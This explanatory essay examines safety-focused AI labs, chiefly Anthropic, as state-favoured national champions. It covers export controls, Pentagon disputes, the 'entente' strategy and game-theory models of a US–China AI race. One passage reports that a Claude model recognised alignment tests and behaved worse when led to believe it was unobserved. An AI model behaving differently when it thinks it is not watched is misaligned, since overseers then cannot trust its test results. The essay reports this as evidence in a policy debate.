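# Safety-focused AI labs as national champions: export controls, defense contracts and state power over the leading lab

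## What a national champion is, and why safety-focused labs want to lead

A national champion is a private firm that a state favours, protects and relies on to serve national goals. The firm keeps its shareholders and managers and still has to make money, but the government steers contracts, licences or market share its way. France based much of its industrial policy on this model between 1945 and 1975. Governments mostly choose champions in industries where they would not want to depend on foreign suppliers during a war, such as aircraft, energy or telecommunications.

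Advanced AI has become one of those industries. Some of the leading American companies are safety-focused labs, which say they build advanced AI in order to reduce its dangers. Since 2024 some of these labs, especially Anthropic, have also argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and have sold their models to defense and intelligence agencies. Both activities bring a lab closer to the state. The lab may gain a champion's protection, but officials may also end up deciding what happens to its models. The case for wanting a careful company in the lead would then need to be reconsidered, because it depends on the company making those decisions.

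### What each side gets: AT&T

The American telephone company AT&T was in effect a national champion for most of the twentieth century. Regulators let it run nearly all of the country's long-distance service and most of the local service, and for decades they backed its ban on attaching other firms' equipment to its network. In exchange, it accepted controls on its prices and built radar and anti-aircraft missile systems for the armed forces. In 1949 President Truman asked the company to take over managing Sandia, the government laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons. AT&T ran it until 1993 and charged no fee.

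AT&T's usefulness to the military helped it in an antitrust case. Also in 1949, the Justice Department sued to make AT&T give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department wanted AT&T to keep the factories, and in 1956 the government settled. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and stay out of nearly every business other than regulated telephone service. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Pentagon objected again but lost, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. So one part of a government can try to protect a champion from another part, but it doesn't always succeed.

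A government seldom needs a statute to make a national champion comply. After the Second World War, Japanese ministries ran much of their industrial policy through "administrative guidance", requests that firms tended to follow because the same officials controlled loans, import permits, licences and government contracts.

### The labs that began with safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and promised to build AI that benefits everyone. Anthropic followed in 2021. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Anthropic has published the fullest account of why it wants to lead, and most of the conflicts with the state since 2024 involve it.

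CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the Anthropic chief executive's account of the company's founding. In 2019 and 2020 Amodei and his later cofounders worked at OpenAI, where they measured how AI models improved with more computation and more data. Those models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the group forecast that the trend would hold for models costing $10 billion. They concluded that the technology would matter for national security and that somebody had to build it with great care. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders accepted the forecast, but he and his colleagues did not think the leaders took the need for care seriously, and the group left at the end of 2020. He also noted that OpenAI had started out with claims about building AI this carefully, so by his account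 one company had already failed to keep up a founding commitment to safety before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic is blunt about the dangers of AI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that the problem might turn out to be unsolvable. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* covered in January 2026, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centers and could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of people.

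Safety-focused labs build frontier AI partly because one company abstaining would not stop the technology. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that holding back either deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The older reason safety-focused labs want to lead is research. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that safety work has to happen on frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at a given time. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well those methods work as models grow. If large models do prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from studying them. Paying to use another company's model is not enough, because looking inside a model or retraining it requires having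 built it. Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that safety-motivated research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It said that if the evidence pointed to an unsolvable problem, its job would be to sound the alarm and help stop development.

Another argument for leading is influence over competitors, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a cautious practice, competitors copy it because they want the same staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few such messages those companies usually take an interest in the practice. At the CFR event, he gave the example of Anthropic's rulebook for increasingly dangerous models, which he said other companies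 matched within months.

The research argument only requires a lab to be near the frontier, because a close second can also study frontier models. The influence argument favors being first, though Amodei wrote that the race to the top also works from second place, only less powerfully. Being first rather than close behind therefore gives a lab more influence over its rivals, plus whatever time its lead provides.

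### Five premises

The safety argument for a lab's lead is that the arrival of very powerful AI goes better if a safety-focused lab is ahead. The argument depends on five premises.

1. The lab decides how fast to go. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sorts models into levels, on the analogy of biosafety levels for pathogens, and requires stricter security and deployment measures at each level. In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for slower progress in capabilities across the industry. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators by itself but would do the rest only together with its competitors. A month later Amodei announced voluntary first steps towards a wider framework, which includes speed limits on AI that builds better AI. OpenAI wants to pace development too, as Mowshowitz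 noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

2. The lab decides what to release, and to whom. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei put the delay at about six months in the CFR transcript. The company was unsure how safe the model was, he said, and unsure whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Amodei thinks the wait had real commercial costs.

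3. The lab sets limits on use. Use limits are terms in a lab's contract or policy that forbid certain uses. The important ones here rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and they were the subject of Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

4. The lab decides what values its models are trained on. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. One attraction, Amodei told the CFR audience, is that a company can go before Congress and say which principles it used. The premise requires that the lab itself writes them.

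5. The lab's lead buys time for caution and does not merely speed up rivals. A lab with a margin over its competitors can spend some of it on testing and still not fall behind. A leader also gives everyone else something to chase, and Amodei calls this "a real tension", since "being ahead also accelerates the field".

People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the time would have to come from an agreement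 between the two countries.

Lifland's point is about a country's lead, while premise 5 is about a company's. Amodei connects the two in his entente strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI. A company can use its lead over American rivals to be more cautious only while American companies as a group are far enough ahead of China to slow down. A safety-focused lab therefore has a reason to care about its country's position relative to China, and to ask the government to help strengthen it.

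### Independence, subordination, absorption

Each of premises 1 to 4 is about a decision the lab is supposed to make. A government can leave those decisions to the lab, make some of them itself, or take over the lab.

An independent lab's own managers and board make its decisions, subject to the laws that bind every company. A lab shows this independence when it refuses a request from officials and the refusal stands.

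Anthropic's founders designed its legal structure to reserve such decisions for particular people. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven cofounders holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

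These arrangements guard against impatient investors, but they don't bind a government. A lab could keep every one of these votes and still take its orders from Washington, so refusing a government demand is better evidence of a lab's independence than its list of shareholders.

Subordination means that the lab stays private but the state makes the decisions that matter most for safety. It is visible when a lab ships, withdraws or permits something because officials require it, regardless of what the lab would have chosen. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic shut off its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Export controls are laws that require a licence to provide listed goods, technology or access to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The administration's decision therefore bears directly on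 premise 2.

OpenAI is a milder example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March 2026 that they might approve of one American military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript that Techdirt quoted. Arms makers accept the same limit, as aircraft companies do when they leave the choice of targets to the military. Altman's remark concerned military operations and did not affect the pace of research or the training and release of models. A lab can be subordinate in one matter and independent in others, so it makes sense to consider each decision separately.

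Absorption goes further, making the lab, its staff or its models part of a state-run or state-owned project. It involves a change of owner or employer, as when the government takes possession of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or puts the people who train it on the public payroll. This need not change much for the people inside the lab. The state owned Sandia's laboratory while AT&T managed it, and an AI lab with a similar arrangement could keep its name and most of its researchers.

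As of December 2026, the American government owns none of the leading labs. Anthropic has just gone public, raising $81.3 billion in a share sale that DMNews covered in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Its independence is still in dispute. In October it asked a full federal appeals court to rehear a 2–1 ruling on the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has accepted the government's say over military operations.

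## The proposal for a lead by democracies

Amodei proposed the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He expected powerful AI to cure most diseases and, with less confidence, to reduce poverty. He saw no similar reason to expect peace or democracy, because AI can help either side of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to autocrats. He concluded that democracies would have to deliberately take the lead in AI.

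Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### How the strategy would work

Amodei's coalition of democracies would begin by securing the supply chain for AI. The United States can't do this alone. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* points out that allies control some of the key inputs and decide whose AI enters their markets. RAND is an American research organization that advises the government, and Amodei took the name "entente" from one of its forthcoming papers. The coalition's companies would also train bigger models on more computing power as fast as they could. Meanwhile, the coalition would block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced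 chips and the machines that make them.

These moves should produce a clear lead, which Amodei said could be temporary. The coalition would use it to gain "robust military superiority", which he called the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy.

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that helped other countries acquire civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

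As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to take the same deal and stop competing with the democracies, since they would receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year when the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

The idea of a lead by democracies had support outside Anthropic. Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Zelikow and Cuéllar's co-authors were Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

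The last steps of the plan look the most fragile. Countries will only trade their support for access to AI if they expect to keep it, and allies lost the use of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. An isolated rival also has options other than giving in, including sabotage. Root (2026) modeled the race between the United States and China for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each country's best strategy was to sabotage the other. Amodei acknowledged that the plan would take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

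He also wrote that it would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. This matters for the safety argument because the stick and the carrot both involve deciding which countries receive models and what the armed forces may do with them. A company might advise on those decisions, but a government leading a military coalition is unlikely to leave them to a supplier. So a lab that recommends the entente strategy is recommending a large role for the state in the decisions about release and use (premises 2 and 3).

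### What Amodei added in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Mowshowitz reviewed it and found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The strategy is indeed much the same, but Amodei now had more to say about who might use powerful AI to seize power. He ranked the candidates by how much they worried him:

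1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei added that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need some of these tools for defense, but could turn them on their own citizens.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers. Most of them have no company that can build a frontier model, but a government could seize the data centers on its territory and run one there.
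4. AI companies, including his own.

The tools Amodei had in mind were swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An autocrat with powerful AI would need far fewer people. For this reason, Amodei thinks an AI-enabled autocracy might last much longer than earlier ones and that a balance of power isn't enough, since several autocratic blocs could hold each other in check while each repressed its own population.

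Amodei also put more weight on the possibility that the leader in AI could pull away from everyone else, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Axios reported that by January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei thought that AI might build its own successor without human help within one or two years, and that an authoritarian country must not reach that point first.

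Nuclear weapons might not protect countries that fall behind in AI. Amodei was unsure whether deterrence would work against a country that could use AI to find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy with AI could also win through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

If he is right about the self-reinforcing lead, the entente strategy becomes both more urgent and more dangerous. In 2024 a temporary advantage was supposed to give the democracies time to bargain. Now a temporary advantage at the right moment could become permanent, and a mistake about who deserved it would then be very hard to correct.

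As a safeguard, Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. His main fear about these uses is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". An ordinary army depends on thousands of people agreeing to fight, whereas a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones.

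### The suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, criticized the entente strategy in the month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) interpreted "scaling quickly" as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race rather than an arms race because the winner would end up no better off than the loser. Both sides would lose massively as soon as either finished, since nobody could control what the winner had built.

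The table below shows the difference, with country A's payoff first in each cell and country B's second. The arms race comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher. Building the weapon lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds it alone can take 2 from the other. Tegmark gave no numbers, so −100 stands for any loss far larger than what a winner could gain.

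| | Arms race: B holds back | Arms race: B builds | Suicide race: B holds back | Suicide race: B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

In the arms race, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. If B holds back, A gets 1 instead of 0 by building, and if B builds, A gets −1 instead of −2. B is in the same position, so both build and get −1, although each would get 0 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, A gains nothing by building first. If B holds back, A gets −100 instead of 0 by building, and if B builds, A's choice makes no difference.

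Tegmark's case depends on the claim that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He wrote that most alignment work had trained language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

Amodei's 2026 essay contains at least the outline of a plan. It combines training on written principles, research into models' inner workings, monitoring of models in use, and laws that start with transparency. However, he reported evidence that supports Tegmark's worry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of its alignment tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal beliefs to make it think it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse. A developer in that position can't be sure that good test results mean it has solved the problem.

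Tegmark proposed that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable systems built for specific goals, such as driving cars or developing medicines. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would not allow AGI until its developer could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. For systems that might be uncontrollable, the standards would cover development as well as sale. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

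The argument's weak point is its comparison with drugs and aircraft, because a country doesn't get a chance at military dominance by skipping drug trials. But a government that thinks it can control AGI, or underestimates the danger, might see a large advantage in being the only one to build it. Self-interest leads to Tegmark's rules only if both governments share his view of the risk.

### Losing control or losing to an autocracy

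The suicide-race half of the table treats disaster as certain, while Tegmark only argued that it was very likely. The LessWrong post covers the cases in between. Suppose that whoever finishes first has a probability q of losing control of its AI. Call the value of winning with a controlled AI W, and the value of losing control D, which is a large negative number. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it can expect (1 − q)W + qD. That is worse than 0 whenever

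q > W / (W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. Below the threshold the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also notes that Amodei has put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. On his own estimate, an agreement to hold back could be stable, provided he thinks losing control would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good.

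Above the threshold, however, racing is stable too. A country that expects its rival to build anyway faces the danger of a runaway AI whether or not it builds one too, and it would rather win than lose. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Whether the two countries cooperate depends on how much they trust each other.

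How much the countries need to trust each other depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing control of the AI is worth −20, and the chance of losing control is 10%. If being beaten by the other country is worth −1, a country should hold back once it is at least 45% sure that its rival will do the same. If being beaten is worth −20, because it means permanent dictatorship, the threshold rises to about 90%.

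Tegmark and Amodei disagree about the chance of losing control, which determines whether an agreement to hold back would be worth having. They also seem to disagree about how likely a Chinese victory is to lead to lasting autocracy, which determines how much risk a country should take on an agreement that might fail. A commenter on Tegmark's essay identified the comparison between losing control and more or less eternal authoritarianism as the crux.

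Amodei calls misaligned AI a real risk that is hard to address, though he rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He also thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China". Others think losing would be less terrible. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losing side, and that most humans in charge of such an AI would produce a good future in the long run.

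### Why Amodei doubts treaties

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if all the companies in democracies stopped together, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In his view, the technology is worth too much and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a ban. He described himself as skeptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI.

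He made a possible exception for biological weapons, since dictators don't want large bioterrorist attacks either and treaties against such weapons already exist. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI by governments, and suggested treating some of them as crimes against humanity. Hoping for such a taboo is a little odd given how little he expected from treaties, although it could at least help dissidents and foreign governments condemn a regime that it didn't restrain.

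Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the enforcement argument more precisely in 2024, in a passage the LessWrong post quotes. If two countries are nearly level, either can break an agreement and race ahead to a decisive advantage. Each knows the other can do this, so fear may lead even a government that prefers the agreement to abandon it.

An agreement may still be possible, but verification has to come first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached the same conclusion with a different model that is closer to the choice governments face. They assumed that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each decides only whether to go at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to finish gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, the added danger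 lowers both payoffs by c. A country that goes at a normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

When the rival is cautious, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of winning multiplied by the value of being first rather than second. Suppose that value is 10 and the danger subtracts 2. If caution cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, it gains 3 by accelerating, and both countries will race. If caution only cuts it to 40%, the country gains 1 by accelerating, and mutual caution becomes stable. But in every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, so both need a way to check what the other is doing.

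Abraham and colleagues also considered a race that lasts many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unpredictable point. Cooperation is then easier to sustain, because each country can punish a cheater in later rounds and both can collect the gains from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If AGI is only a year or two away, as Amodei thought possible, a cheater may win before the punishment matters.

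Amodei's alternative to a treaty was to deny China chips. He argued that this could hold back the autocracies for a few years, giving the democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. The model of Abraham and colleagues shows roughly why this might work, although it fits only loosely because its two countries are equals. A rival without chips gains less from accelerating, so a cautious leader keeps more of its chance of finishing first. This approach doesn't require the leader to trust anyone, but it also gives the rival no reason to be careful. Because the rival is behind and has to hurry, Tegmark's concern about corner-cutting still applies to at least one of the two.

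The buffer is also hard to reconcile with the advice to scale quickly. Every month that democracies delay for caution shortens their lead, and Amodei expected chip denial to work for a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. His position has since shifted, and by September 2026 he was calling for slower progress across the industry.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the competition to a marathon, in which countries compete over how widely they adopt AI, rather than a sprint to AGI. On that view, neither half of the table describes the situation very well. Which view is right depends largely on whether AI that improves AI lets the leader extend its lead, which is Amodei's main reason for thinking the next few years will be decisive.

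Tegmark later wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. He called one "Race to superintelligence safely" and said its members usually argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better if their own group gets there first.

### What racing does to regulation

Even if a democratic lead would be valuable, governments may give up too much to get it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments' decisions to drop safety rules because they believe speed matters more and expect to write better rules once they have won. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that each country's decision to do this gives the others a reason to do the same, leaving them all less safe.

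Abiri finds the pattern in both leading countries. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In China, the government dropped a plan to license generative AI services before release from its final rules of July 2023, though it kept political content rules and security assessments. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its deliberations are secret.

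International agreements have also suffered. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but according to Abiri, its only binding commitment was to meet again.

Abiri counts Anthropic among the companies that encouraged this. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it supported efforts to strengthen American "dominance" in AI, and asked it to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. But it also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, so it was still asking for some oversight.

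According to Abiri, sacrificing regulation makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three are false. On the first, he points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

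If leads disappear that quickly, the entente strategy fails early on, and so does Amodei's plan to use a lead to be cautious. But the figures end in February 2025, before AI was doing most of the programming at a company like Anthropic. They show how quickly China could catch up while people did most of the research, whereas Amodei's claim is about what happens after that. He also thought the American advantage was mainly in chips, where he believed China was several years behind, and the gap between models can be narrow even when the gap in chipmaking capacity is wide. Abiri's evidence is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary lead will last, but it isn't enough to determine whether a self-reinforcing one would.

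The criticism fits Amodei's program less well than it fits Cruz's. Amodei wants to slow China down and regulate American companies at the same time, and Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to be more open about safety. But politicians can accept the part about beating China and ignore the rest. In January 2026, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected chip controls and "judicious regulation", after he and other AI executives had spent several years telling them that the country was in a race.

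### Which countries count as democracies

The entente strategy assumes that the coalition's members are democracies and will remain so. Amodei gave no test for membership and usually wrote of the United States and its democratic allies as though the list were obvious.

His own ranking shows why it might not be. He placed competitive democracies second among the threats, and explained that their citizens are normally protected by law and by the need for many people's cooperation. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army for domestic policing. AI could get around such safeguards because it takes so few people to operate. He added that some of them were "already gradually eroding in some democracies", without naming the countries. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also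 attack it.

A government could exploit some of the gaps without breaking the law. Amodei thought it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but powerful AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore favored new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive should help oversee the most powerful systems.

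The coalition could do little if its leading member, the United States, abused its power. The other members could hardly expel it, because they would have no lead in AI without it. Amodei's rule about defensive uses is meant to address this by limiting what even democratic governments may do. But a government has to adopt the rule, and a government whose safeguards are eroding is the least likely to do so. Its suppliers could refuse to help, which was the purpose of Anthropic's use limits, although the government could then look for another supplier.

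Some critics doubt that Anthropic follows the rule itself. According to The Decoder, they pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the American immigration agency ICE track migrants. The partnership doesn't show that anyone used Claude to track migrants, but a company that sells through a contractor depends on the contractor and its customers to respect the line between defense and domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI companies' connection to the government was necessary but "must have limits and boundaries", and that outsiders should watch it carefully.

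## Lobbying for controls on chip exports

The entente strategy only works if governments keep the best AI chips out of China, and Anthropic has lobbied hard for export controls on them. In 2025 Amodei called these controls the most important policy for American national security in any field, according to the CFR transcript.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. Whether a chip is on the list depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can carry out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Data-center chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some lower-scoring ones with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H200, which companies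 use to train and run advanced models, scores about 15,800.

The exporter applies for the licence, and BIS considers who owns the customer as well as where the chips are going. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell listed chips to a company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to its subsidiary in Singapore. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS reviews some applications case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, which means it nearly always rejects them.

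Companies soon found ways around the list. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than its best product had. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that BIS had relied too much on connection speed and underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS restricted the H800 a year later, and Nvidia turned to the H20, which is less efficient for training but good at running finished models.

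Other chips reach China through intermediaries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of the chips involved may have ended up in China.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network didn't count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

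### The DeepSeek essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said had cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not.

He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older, but its quality was perhaps what those models could have reached at half the training cost. He therefore considered an eightfold saving over American models from a year earlier normal, and he doubted that DeepSeek had saved even that much. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered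 the better model.

He also did not think cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips. When a lab learns to train the same model for half the money, it usually spends the same amount or more and gets a better model. Whoever has more chips can still train better models, so an efficiency gain makes it riskier to let a rival buy them.

Amodei expected powerful AI to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

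DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei responded that the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also wanted the government to ban the H20, which was still legal to sell.

The essay predicted that only a few companies would be able to build good reasoning models once everyone had scaled up the new training method. That prediction has not held up well. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

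### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's March 2025 proposals to the White House included controls on the H20 and a requirement that countries sign an agreement with the American government before hosting more than 50,000 advanced chips. Amodei told the CFR audience that the company had also asked for help against industrial espionage, since some of its most valuable secrets are "a few lines of code". He also wanted about 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Governments typically give national champions this kind of help, and Anthropic asked for it a year before its dispute with the Pentagon.

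In April Anthropic wrote to the Commerce Department in support of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule put countries into three tiers. Most developed countries could buy chips freely, and countries such as China and Russia could buy almost none. Countries in the middle tier could buy large numbers if the data centers' operators gave security guarantees. Buyers there could get about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a license, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could split up their orders to stay under it. Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling tall tales.

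The government followed some of this advice and then reversed itself.

| Date | What the government did | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the Diffusion Rule | Supported it, with a lower limit on unlicensed sales |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Had asked for this |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Had asked to keep the rule |
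| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again | Objected |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 | Objected |
| November 2026 | Required licences for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Had urged it to close loopholes |

Anthropic also restricted its own sales. It already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere more than 50% owned by companies based in China or other unsupported countries. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

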